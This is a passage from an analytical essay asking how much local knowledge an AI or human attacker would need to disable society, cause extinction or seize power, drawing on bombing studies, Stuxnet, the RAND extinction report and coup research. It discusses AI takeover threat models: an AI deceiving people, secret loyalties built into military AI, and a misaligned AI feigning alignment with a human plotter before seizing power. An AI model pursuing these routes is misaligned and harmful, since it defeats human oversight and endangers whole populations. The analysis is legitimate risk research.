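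But Mattis accepted that the method had helped with targeting "closed systems" such as power grids, road networks and railways, where planners can measure the effects. His complaint about unattainable knowledge applies mainly to predicting how leaders and societies will behave, which matters much more for seizing a country than for cutting off its electricity. His memorandum is therefore weaker evidence against the asymmetry than it first appears.

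Planners can also misjudge a closed system, as they did with the German grid. In principle they could have got the facts right, because the grid had a definite amount of spare capacity, whereas no such fact existed about whether the German people would give up. Even a closed system is not fully closed, because repair crews and customers start to change it as soon as somebody attacks it.

Some in the American forces disagreed with Mattis. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* reported several years later that new Air Force doctrine would again support an effects-based approach. The dispute was partly about the roles of the services, since critics thought the method favoured aircraft over ground troops. Some of Mattis's examples are also open to argument. He cites the 1999 Kosovo war as a case of precise bombing alone proving ineffective, but Serbia withdrew its forces after 78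 days of bombing without a ground invasion.

### How long does the damage last?

Bombing can stop production for weeks or months. Economists have tested whether it does lasting harm by comparing places that were heavily bombed with places that were not.

The best-known study is Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002). American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, destroying almost half of their buildings, killing about 300,000 people and leaving two-fifths of the population homeless. But about 80% of the 303 cities in the study suffered almost no damage. Kyoto escaped because American planners thought destroying such a historic city might strengthen Japanese resistance, and some northern cities were largely out of range. The undamaged cities show roughly what would have happened to the others without the bombing.

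Let ρ be the fraction of a wartime shock to a city's size that is still there later. The study estimates

growth from 1947 to 1960 = (ρ − 1) × growth from 1940 to 1947 + other influences.

If bombing permanently shrank cities, ρ would be 1 and wartime losses would not help predict later growth. If cities recovered completely, ρ would be 0, and a city that had lost 20% more than another would later grow by about 20% more. Cities also grew or shrank during the war for reasons unrelated to bombs, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of wartime growth that they could predict from deaths and destroyed buildings per head.

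Davis and Weinstein estimate ρ − 1 at −1.048, so ρ is about zero and the typical city had regained its relative size by 1960. When they allow for pre-war growth, recovery was about three-quarters complete by 1960 and complete by 1965. Government money for rebuilding explains little of it. By their figures, Hiroshima lost more than a fifth of its people at once and returned to its earlier growth path somewhat more slowly than other cities. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, a study of Hiroshima alone, finds that activity within the city returned to its pre-war spatial pattern within five years, even though the bomb had completely destroyed the centre. In later work on 114 Japanese cities, Davis and Weinstein found that a typical city recovered even its particular pre-war industries.

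These results count strongly against the idea that crude destruction is enough for lasting disablement. But they concern only the *relative* sizes of cities, so they would not show whether the war had made every Japanese city permanently poorer by the same amount. Most of the people also survived. In the average city with any deaths, the bombing killed about 1% of the inhabitants. People who had lost their homes could return with their knowledge of trades and suppliers. An attacker who wants a factory out of action only until next spring could also succeed even if the city recovers within fifteen years.

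Vietnam is a harder test because it was much poorer. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 districts, using American military records of bombs, missiles and rockets. The United States dropped at least three times the weight of munitions in the Vietnam War that it dropped in the Second World War. About 70% of the munitions that hit the sample districts fell on a tenth of them. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

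American forces did not choose these districts at random, and they might have avoided or targeted places that were going to prosper anyway. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the old border between North and South Vietnam, to predict how heavily it was bombed. Foreign powers chose that line in 1954 and could easily have chosen the 16th or the 18th. The heavily bombed districts were somewhat poorer than others in the early 1990s, but they grew faster afterwards. Miguel and Roland found no lasting harm by 2002, as measured by poverty rates, consumption, electricity supply, literacy and population density. Extra state investment in the bombed areas seems to have helped.

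Miguel and Roland (2023), in *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”*, reported that they had placed every district in the study about two degrees of latitude, or more than 200 kilometres, too far north. Correcting the error changed the estimates only modestly.

As with Japan, comparing districts can't show how much the war harmed the country as a whole. Miguel and Roland point out that in 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. They call it speculative to blame the war for that gap. The countries also differed in other ways, including Vietnam's decades of central planning.

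Bombed areas don't always recover, either. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports mixed findings: bombed cities in West Germany recovered much as Japan's had, but those in East Germany didn't follow that pattern. *Apocalypse Laos* (Riaño and Valencia, 2021) studied one of the heaviest bombing campaigns in history and found that the bombed parts of Laos are still poorer than the rest. One likely reason is that many unexploded bombs are still in the ground, where they kill farmers and keep people off the land. So crude bombing can cause lasting harm if the weapons remain dangerous after the attack.

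In all these countries the bombing eventually stopped, and in Japan and West Germany the former enemy helped with the recovery. An AI that wanted to keep a society disabled could continue attacking. The Leuna oil plant seems a better guide to that situation than Hiroshima. The attackers succeeded at Leuna, but they had to keep watch on the plant and return every time it recovered.

### Sabotaging one plant

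Sabotage by computer needs much less force than bombing, so it may need more knowledge. The best-studied case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that secretly damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel.

Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran, but did physical damage on almost none of them because its makers had written it to act only where it found equipment arranged as it was at the Natanz plant. General know-how was enough to spread the program, but to break the centrifuges without alerting the operators, its makers must have known in detail how that plant worked. According to press reports, they rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type.

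Stuxnet had modest results. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have broken about 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 or so centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Jon Lindsay concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that attacks of this kind are so complicated that they mainly help strong states against weaker ones, contrary to the common view that computers give the weak a cheap weapon.

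Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) questions whether attackers have a general advantage. Slayton defines the balance between two particular opponents by comparing the value of each side's operation minus its cost. The main cost is the skill an organisation needs to manage complicated technology. Slayton argues that attackers have done well mostly because defenders manage their systems badly and attackers usually have simpler goals, such as stealing a file. Precise physical effects can be very expensive to achieve. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than defending against it cost Iran.

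That counts against the asymmetry for precise attacks. But Slayton also estimates that each side valued its goal at perhaps a hundred times what it spent, so the cost is unlikely to have deterred anyone. An AI could also lower the costs by doing skilled work cheaply. It would still need facts about the particular plant, and good results in cyber tests would not show that it had them. It might find many of them on the plant's computers after breaking in, but searching takes time and risks discovery.

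In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that saboteurs face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, because they have to learn how somebody else's system behaves and stay hidden while working through it. An attacker in a hurry has less time to learn the system, so the attack will tend to be weak or have unintended effects. A more intense attack is easier to notice and harder to control.

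He tests this on five Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, after more than a year of preparation by Maschmeyer's account, hackers cut off power to over 200,000 customers. Engineers restored it within about six hours, partly by driving to substations and operating the equipment by hand. A more sophisticated attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. NotPetya, a program released in June 2017, destroyed data and spread by itself. It was fast and very harmful, but its makers lost control of it. It reached companies in dozens of countries, including Russia, and the White House later put the damage at around $10 billion.

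Five operations by one state in one country are a small sample, and all five came before today's AI systems. The trilemma also matters less to some attackers than to others. Russia presumably did not want NotPetya to damage Russian companies, but an attacker that only wanted to destroy would not care where the malware spread and could give up control for speed and intensity.

Even so, most of NotPetya's victims recovered. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly its whole computer network and rebuilt it in about ten days. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that this was possible because one copy of some essential data had survived in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to take the computer holding it offline before the attack.

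## How much would an attacker need to know to kill everyone?

Maersk could rebuild its network because one copy of the data had survived. Humanity might also recover from a few survivors, so killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that extinction must therefore be argued for separately. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and some would probably adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody stopped the disaster, why no group lived through it and why any survivors did not rebuild.

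In September 2026, AI researchers said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry about people using a very powerful AI as a weapon or losing control of one. In both cases the attacker, whether human or AI, would still have to reach everyone.

### RAND's three routes

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its studies of nuclear strategy, examines whether AI could kill everyone. They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the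 team was initially sceptical about AI doom. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and did not assess whether an AI would try to cause it.

They examined nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering, which here means deliberately overheating the planet.

Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer writes, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

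RAND's researchers could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to their report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The main difficulty for the attacker is that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening.

Of the routes to extinction, geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The report calls it "a true extinction threat", although it was unclear what an AI would contribute to it. Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles.

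From these cases the authors derived four things an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers;
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover what it is doing.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Control over physical systems might come suddenly. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that a software update could turn millions of ordinary robots into adversaries.

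An AI could meet all four requirements without the kind of knowledge a central planner needs, such as what a tonne of steel is worth in one workshop compared with another. The fourth does take some local knowledge, because deceiving people requires knowing what they expect to see and who is likely to check.

### The last survivors

If a disaster killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, about 820,000 would still be alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99995% of people to leave only 4,000.

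This calculation treats everyone as equally exposed, but in practice the reason people survive matters a lot. If one person in 10,000 were resistant to a disease, a town of 50,000 would have five survivors, who might never meet anyone from the next town. A fishing village that the disease never reached would still have its families, its boats and people who knew how to use them.

Let N be the number of people, c the share of them that an attack reaches, and d the share of those reached who die. The number of survivors is

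S = N × [(1 − c) + c(1 − d)].

Suppose an attack reaches 99.9% of people and kills 99.99% of those it reaches. About nine million people survive, of whom 8.2 million were never reached and 0.8 million were reached but lived. Making the weapon deadlier can reduce only the 0.8 million, so the attacker has to find the other 8.2 million to kill them.

An attacker would need more local knowledge as the killing went on. Killing most people may take general know-how and a great deal of power, but no understanding of anyone's trade or loyalties. Finding the remaining groups takes local knowledge, such as which valley still has people in it and where they went last winter, and this becomes outdated whenever they move. The attack also destroys many of the attacker's sources, since there may be no tax office or telephone network left to help locate survivors.

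Extinction is a more specific outcome than killing a great many people, because a single surviving community can be enough to prevent it. In the example of the town with ten districts, causing extinction is like producing one exact pattern of lit and dark districts, while killing a great many people is like causing a blackout somewhere in the town.

Killing everyone would probably also take a long time. Suppose 1,000 groups are in hiding and an attacker has an even chance each year of finding any group that remains. After ten years, about one group is left on average, and after about 14 years there is a 95% chance that none are left. If the annual chance of finding each group is only 10%, reaching that 95% chance takes about 94 years. These figures assume that the groups never split up or get better at hiding. An attacker that found nobody for a year would not know whether any groups remained.

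Extinction by these means therefore looks likely to take repeated attacks, as the bombing campaign against the Leuna oil plant did. Vermeer similarly says that an AI would need to take further action after society had begun to collapse. But according to the RAND report, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would shut down once enough people had died. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, records one sceptic's argument based on this dependence. The sceptic expected AI to become superintelligent before it could maintain itself, so that it would fail along with civilisation and leave some humans alive. That outcome depends on whether an AI could keep itself running without people.

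The survivors might also die without anyone hunting them. The RAND report notes that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild. It adds that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so no single method would have to come as close to killing everyone.

Geoengineering is different because it would not require finding anyone. If no part of the planet were habitable, people in hiding would die along with everyone else. This is the clearest case of force replacing knowledge, which may be why geoengineering troubled the RAND team most. But the attacker would have to direct large-scale industrial production and conceal both the work and its purpose. It would therefore need to know more about the people who might notice, including what each of them could see and what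 would make them suspicious. The RAND team thinks nobody could do this by accident.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

An attacker also has to make a weapon that works. In an interview published by the Schar School (2024) at George Mason University, the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that policymakers tend to think about biological weapons as if they were nuclear ones. Scarce materials are the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon, but she argues that the main obstacle to a biological one is knowledge, and that experience from civilian work does not carry over easily.

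Much of what an attacker would need to know is tacit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to bioweapons*, draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argues that living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them, so programmes seldom achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. Her earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that success depends partly on how managers organise the work. Secret programmes do worse because secrecy stops knowledge from spreading among the people who need it.

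The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known failure. According to a summary of William Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo’s Biological Weapons Program* (2001), the cult had been developing biological weapons since 1990 and had tried to use them, including against the imperial family. Those attacks failed, although the cult had plenty of money and had recruited trained scientists. In March 1995 it killed 12 people on the Tokyo subway, but with a chemical weapon.

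Aum's members had enough local knowledge, since they lived in Japan and could find crowds whenever they wanted to. They failed because they lacked practical skill, so their failure doesn't support a Hayekian argument against extinction. It does support Timothy B. Lee's separate point about trial and error.

One cult is a weak basis for a general rule. *Book review: Barriers to Bioweapons* says that all five of the programmes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied failed at some level, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union. But those two states did produce weapons, so enough people and money can partly overcome a lack of practical skill. An AI might also be able to hire people who already had the skill, or deceive them into helping. But it could not tell them what the work was for and might have to keep them from talking to one another, which would create the problem Ben Ouagrham-Gormley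 describes.

### What if the AI gained control first?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more attention to such dangers, published a reply a month after the RAND report. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear war, pathogens and climate. It argues that RAND's researchers had in effect tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves.

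This is a fair criticism of RAND's method. The hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario of a certain kind, and examining three scenarios could refute that but not confirm it. Still, the objection doesn't show how much an attacker would need to know, because a method nobody has thought of could need any amount of knowledge. Most new methods would also still have difficulty reaching people in remote places. A reader complained in a comment under the reply that it names no concrete route that RAND missed.

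*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how humanity could be wiped out without anyone intending it. Robots gradually become the main producers and consumers in the world economy, and then most of the electorate. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Machines kill the people who rebel, and within a few years of the end of farming, most of the others have starved or died from other side effects of the machine economy. This story doesn't contradict RAND's conclusion that extinction was implausible without intent, because that conclusion applied only to RAND's own three scenarios.

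The machines in this story take over the land people live on, so they don't have to search for anyone. But they have to run an entire economy, which takes more local knowledge than anything else discussed so far. The story gets around this problem by having many robots trade with one another, so no single mind has to plan everything. It also falls a little short of RAND's standard, because Critch and Tsimerman define an omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and a few remote communities might outlast the farms. Those communities would be safe only while the machines had no use for their land.

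The Observatory's more important objection is that an AI could take control first. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. For example, the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". In the comments, a defender of the reply adds that genocides have needed little technology and that an AI might have billions of years.

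One commenter objects that this changes the question, since RAND asked only about ways of killing everyone. The report did have that scope, but Vermeer told the public in an article that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of us all, and a reader would reasonably take that to cover an AI already in charge.

Control would also make it much easier to find people. Under a working government, most people live at known addresses, and their neighbours and local officials know who they are. People have no reason to hide until they realise they are in danger. Officials already have local knowledge that an outside attacker would lack, and a ruler can order them to use it.

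An AI that ruled for long enough might not need to kill anyone. If women had about one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the last, and 8.2 billion people would die out in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. But this would work only on people within the AI's reach. If one group of 4,000 escaped, found enough land and doubled every generation, it would number more than eight billion after 21 generations. So the AI would still have to know about everyone who got away, and it would have to stay in control the whole time.

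The Observatory's defender thinks that humans would probably never regain control once they lost it, but offers no argument for this. RAND seems right that killing everyone directly would be very hard without a method that works everywhere on the planet. That is little reassurance if an AI could take control without killing many people, because humans could permanently lose control of their future even if the AI never tried to kill the rest.

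## How much must one know to seize power?

An AI that wanted control would have to take it from the people who have it now. Plotters and conquerors have often done this without killing many people or understanding the economy they took over. But they had to know whose orders soldiers and officials would follow, and this local knowledge goes out of date when someone changes jobs or sides. Seizing power takes much less local knowledge than Hayek's planner would need to run an economy, but more than a bomber needs to wreck a city.

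### A small part of the state

In *Coup d'État*, a handbook first published in 1968, the military strategist Edward Luttwak (2016) defines a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus". The plotters then use that segment to take control of the rest of the state from the government. Unlike revolutionaries, they have no crowds behind them, and they don't start with their own army, so their power has to come from the state itself.

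A large bureaucracy divides its work among departments with fixed procedures, and its officials will usually carry out an order if it comes from the right source at the right level. Soldiers and police do so even more reliably. Plotters can therefore seize power by controlling the few offices that issue the important orders. They don't need to know how to collect taxes or run a hospital, because the people who do will normally come to work the next morning.

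Plotters need to know their small segment very well, though. Luttwak's tables suggest what he expected them to find out. The tables compare formal structures with real chains of command, trace where one year's military academy class ended up, assess the recruitment prospects in a single battalion, and list the telecommunications equipment of the police in Ghana in 1967. Little of this information would help anyone carry out a coup in another country.

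Collecting this knowledge is also dangerous. A plotter who asks the wrong colonel may be shot, a worse risk than the dishonest answer a planner may get from asking a factory manager how much steel he needs. Plotters have to agree beforehand on who will do what and who will get which job afterwards, and rulers employ spies to overhear such conversations. Before its civil war, Syria had five competing services that spied on its own people. Luttwak adds that a ruler's agents may start a plot to see who joins.

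Rulers can keep several armed forces that don't talk to one another, so that plotters have to know and win over people in each. South Korea gave up this protection in 1977, when it merged three military security organisations into one under American pressure. Two years later, after the president was assassinated, the general in charge of the merged command used it to seize power. Luttwak thinks the general could not have done so if the three had still been rivals. But *The Myth of Coup-Proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that such precautions give rulers more time in power without removing the risk of a coup.

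Some states are hard to seize however much the plotters know. Luttwak writes that officials in the most advanced countries judge whether an order is proper before they carry it out. He thinks plotters could carry out a coup in Britain but would not stay in power for long, because the public and the civil service would act to restore a legitimate government.

### Guessing who will win

Luttwak's plotters win by being faster, more secretive and better informed than their opponents. The political scientist Naunihal Singh proposed a different explanation in *Seizing Power* (2014), after 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", according to a definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. An officer who hears that a coup is under way wants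 to be on the winning side, which will be the one that most other officers choose.

A small calculation shows why the officer's own opinions may matter so little. Suppose that ending up on the losing side costs him 10, in prison or worse, and that being on the winning side is worth 2. He also likes the government, so staying loyal is worth an extra 3 to him whatever happens. If p is the probability that the coup succeeds, he joins it when

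2p − 10(1 − p) > 2(1 − p) − 10p + 3,

which simplifies to p > 0.625. An officer with no preference would join at 0.5. The loyal officer needs somewhat better odds, but he still joins a coup he dislikes if he thinks it has a two-thirds chance. And p depends on the other officers, who are all trying to guess what he and the rest will do.

Predicting whether a coup will succeed from the officers' private feelings would take a great deal of local knowledge. In a group of ten colonels, the first might be willing to rebel alone, the second once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth. When the first rebels, the other nine follow. But if the second is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, nobody follows the first and the coup fails. Someone who knew nine of the colonels perfectly but was slightly wrong about the second would predict the opposite outcome.

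Plotters can avoid this problem by changing what everyone believes. If a broadcast convinces all the colonels that five of their colleagues have already joined, six of them will come over, and the remaining four will follow one by one. The plotters don't have to know which colonel is cautious. This is why they so often seize the radio station first, and why Singh in effect advises them to use the broadcast to say that they have already won, rather than to explain why they deserve to. The influence of these beliefs also helps explain why coups are seldom bloody. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the officers Singh interviewed were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause.

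A message can replace a lot of knowledge about individuals, much as extra bombs can replace knowledge of targets. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, this worked against the plotters, who included the heads of the armed forces and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) recounts Singh's finding that Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and they called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

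But a message works only if people believe it, and what they will believe varies from place to place. Orbach, a historian of the German and Japanese armies, gives two examples. In July 1944 the officers who tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Once people learned that Hitler had survived, this claim was no longer credible, because everyone assumed that the soldiers would not turn against him while he lived. In February 1936 junior officers with more than a thousand men occupied central Tokyo, and some senior generals seemed ready to support them. Then the emperor said he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself if his generals did not act. After that, nobody of importance could back the coup, since the rebels themselves regarded his authority as divine.

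In Turkey in 2016, the rebels captured a major television station and broadcast from it, as Singh would have recommended. But President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that plotters can no longer silence their opponents and have to be more convincing than they are. He also notes that seven of the eight coups Singh examined closely took place in Ghana, so some of the lessons may apply only there. Even in Ghana, The Strategy Bridge notes, a 1967 coup collapsed when mid-ranking officers arrested its leaders out of loyalty to the government.

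### Why generals do better than captains

Singh's data cover 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He divided them by their leaders' rank: generals at the top, majors and colonels in the middle, and junior officers and enlisted men at the bottom. Orbach reports that Singh found the chance of success rises with rank. This is a little surprising on the battle view, because the officers in the middle command the fighting units. Singh argues that generals have the connections and prestige to make a coup look like a settled matter.

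Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, later examined 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. They sorted the plotters by political standing, which usually goes with rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he helped overthrow the Egyptian king in 1952 and when he pushed aside General Naguib in 1954, but he counts as an insider in the second coup because he was by then a member of the ruling junta. Insiders succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts (146 out of 191) and outsiders in 29% (83 out of 286).

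The gap is large, and differences in knowledge may explain some of it. A chief of staff has known the other generals for decades and doesn't have to ask dangerous questions to find out what they think, while a captain has to guess. But insiders also have authority and troops, so we can't tell from the data how much of the gap is due to what they know.

An AI trying to seize a government from outside would start out knowing less than the captain. It might break into officers' messages and read them on a scale no captain could match. It would still miss what officers say only in person, and both plotters and loyalists have good reason to keep the most important things out of writing.

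The success rate of about one half also makes coups look easier than they are. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. People who never learn enough to make a serious attempt don't appear in the data. The standard of success is also low. Albrecht and colleagues count a coup as successful if the plotters held power for ten days, which shows that they seized power but hardly tests their ability to govern.

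### The Netherlands, 1940

A strong enough foreign conqueror needs to know even less about anyone's loyalties. Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May 1940 and bombed Rotterdam on 14 May, and most of the Dutch forces surrendered the same day. Recent Dutch research estimates that the bombing killed at least about 1,150 people, whereas older estimates were between 800 and 900. The country had just under nine million inhabitants, so 1,150 deaths amounted to roughly one person in every 7,700.

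The Dutch were already losing when the bombing of Rotterdam killed one in 7,700 of the country's people. In four days of fighting, German paratroopers had captured the bridges south of the city, and tanks had crossed them and reached its edge. The main defensive line in the centre of the country had broken the day before. French troops sent to help had fallen back, the queen and the cabinet had left for London, and the Germans were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. The raid persuaded General Winkelman, the Dutch commander, that fighting on would only get more civilians killed. Deaths on that scale would not necessarily make another country surrender. Allied bombing killed far more people in Germany, and the German government fought on until armies had overrun the country.

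The Germans had first tried something closer to a coup. On the opening day they landed troops at three airfields around The Hague, hoping to capture the queen, the government and the army command. This plan depended on knowing exactly where a few people were and how well the Dutch had defended the approaches. It failed, and the Dutch retook the airfields within hours. The Germans then defeated them with a less precise attack, using an armoured division and a fleet of bombers.

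The conquest relied on the Dutch state working like the machine Luttwak describes. Winkelman ordered his soldiers to stop fighting, and they obeyed, except in the province of Zeeland, where troops held out for a few more days. The Germans did not have to find out which battalion commanders were wavering, because one man could surrender for nearly all of them. The senior civil servants stayed in their posts and ran the ministries under a German commissioner. If the Dutch army had been a loose collection of militias, the same bombs might not have produced a surrender, because nobody could have surrendered on behalf of them all.

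Even so, the government in London kept the merchant fleet and the colonies on the Allied side, and Allied armies ended the German occupation five years later. An AI that wanted to keep control of a country permanently would have to deal with everyone who might come to the country's rescue.

### Myanmar, 2021

Myanmar's army seized power in one morning, on 1 February 2021, hours before a newly elected parliament was due to meet. Soldiers detained the president, the civilian leader Aung San Suu Kyi and many members of her party. By the end of the day the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, was in charge of the country.

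Few coup plotters have known their target as well as Myanmar's generals did. The army had ruled the country for about fifty years and had written the constitution, which gave it a quarter of the seats in parliament and control of the police. Albrecht and colleagues cite the generals' coup as an example of one by elite officers who want to stop political reform. The generals had good reason to think their soldiers would obey, and nearly all the soldiers did.

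They seem to have been badly wrong about everyone else. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff went on strike within days, and hundreds of thousands of people joined the protests. When the army shot demonstrators, some of their friends took up arms, and several of the ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades trained and joined them. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by about 18% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2021. (A severe wave of Covid-19 that summer accounts for part of this.)

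The army also lost ground. The coup took a morning, but a BBC study published nearly four years later, in December 2024, found that the army fully controlled only 21% of the country's territory. Ethnic armies and resistance groups held 42%, and the two sides were fighting over most of the rest. These figures make the army's position look worse than it was, because it still held the largest cities, and parts of the borderlands had been outside its control long before the coup. In 2025 it won some territory back, partly because China put pressure on its opponents.

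The case fits Singh's claim that street protests seldom stop a coup that the army backs. It also fits Luttwak's distinction between carrying out a coup and staying in power, although Myanmar's population did not manage to restore the old government either. To seize the capital, the generals had to predict the behaviour of a few hundred officers whom they had trained and promoted. Seizing the whole country required them to predict what millions of strangers would do, and after half a century of ruling those people they still did not know enough to do so.

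### What automation would change

So far everyone who seized power needed other people to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that this need could disappear. If robots replaced soldiers and AI systems replaced officials, one person could stage a coup without persuading anyone. The report is about AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, ones that surpass the best human experts in skills such as cyber attack and strategic planning. The plotters it describes are mostly human, typically a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company.

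Forethought describes four ways for someone to get hold of enough automated force:

1. A leader insists that military AI systems obey him personally, and they follow his orders even when those are illegal.
2. A developer builds a secret loyalty into the systems before the army buys them, and each generation of AI passes it on to the next.
3. An attacker breaks into the army's systems, disabling some and taking command of others.
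4. Someone uses AI to design and manufacture a private robot army before the government notices.

None of these requires the plotter to know which officers were at the academy together. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept the others from intervening, so even a partly automated army could be at risk.

But the plotter still needs some local knowledge. Whoever gives the order to march has to know which systems will obey it, whether another official can countermand it, and what the machines will do if a court declares it illegal. An attacker from outside has to know which networks the robots are on and who can switch them off by hand. Forethought itself imagines a head of state asking an AI adviser whether the army's systems are loyal enough to support a coup, as Luttwak's plotters asked about battalions. Automation therefore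 seems to replace the need to know people's loyalties with a need to know the machines and who commands them.

The new knowledge may be much easier to get, partly because copies of the same software tend to behave alike. Suppose a plotter needs ten battalions and is 80% sure of each. If their human commanders decide independently, the chance that all ten join him is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten battalions run the same software, and he is 80% sure of it, the chance is 80%. He has only one thing to find out, but if he is wrong he loses all ten. Forethought makes a similar point about hacking. If one company's AI designed most of an army's systems in a hurry, the systems may share weaknesses, and discovering a few could be enough to compromise most of them.

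A plotter who has a copy of the system can also study it in private without being reported. The plotter can give it the same illegal order a thousand times in slightly different words and note when it complies, which nobody can do with a colonel. Mainly insiders have this advantage, since an outsider would first have to steal a copy, and it shrinks if somebody checks the records of what people ask the system to do, as Forethought recommends.

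Forethought warns that someone might stage a successful coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims, and that the systems might later take power for themselves. This would be a convenient route for a misaligned AI because the human plotter would supply the local knowledge about whom to arrest and which ministry to occupy first. If the other systems were copies of itself, the AI could also predict fairly well what they would do, an advantage no human conspirator has had. That would largely remove the guessing that decides the coups Singh describes. The AI would know less about systems from other developers.

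Governments could use that last weakness. Forethought advises them to buy military AI from several independent companies and to prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. This applies Luttwak's advice about rival security forces to software. If the ten battalions ran three unrelated systems, the plotter who was 80% sure of each system would be back to a 51% chance of getting all of them. But generals dislike forces that can't work together, and the South Korean merger shows how easily governments can remove this protection for a sensible reason like better coordination.

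Until armies are largely automated, an AI would have to work through human officers, whose expectations it could try to influence directly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it, and it tells all of them at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. This would be more effective than a radio speech, because each officer would get the message privately from a source he trusted. It might still fail, as the German plot did in 1944, if the officers knew something that made the message unbelievable.

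Automation would help less against the strikes and civil disobedience that Myanmar's generals faced. Forethought expects that AI workers could make such resistance ineffective by replacing the people who take part. In Myanmar, they would have had to replace doctors, bank clerks and train drivers within weeks, and they would have needed whatever those people knew about their own patients, customers and stretches of track.

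## Can a ruler live off an economy it does not understand?

A ruler who can't replace a country's doctors and train drivers can leave them at work and take part of what they produce. That requires much less knowledge than planning. Hayek's planner has to decide how much steel each workshop gets, while a tax collector only has to find out how much the workshop sold. A landlord who takes a third of the harvest doesn't need to know which corner of a field drains badly, because the farmer knows and will plant accordingly, since he keeps the other two-thirds.

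### Bandits who settle down

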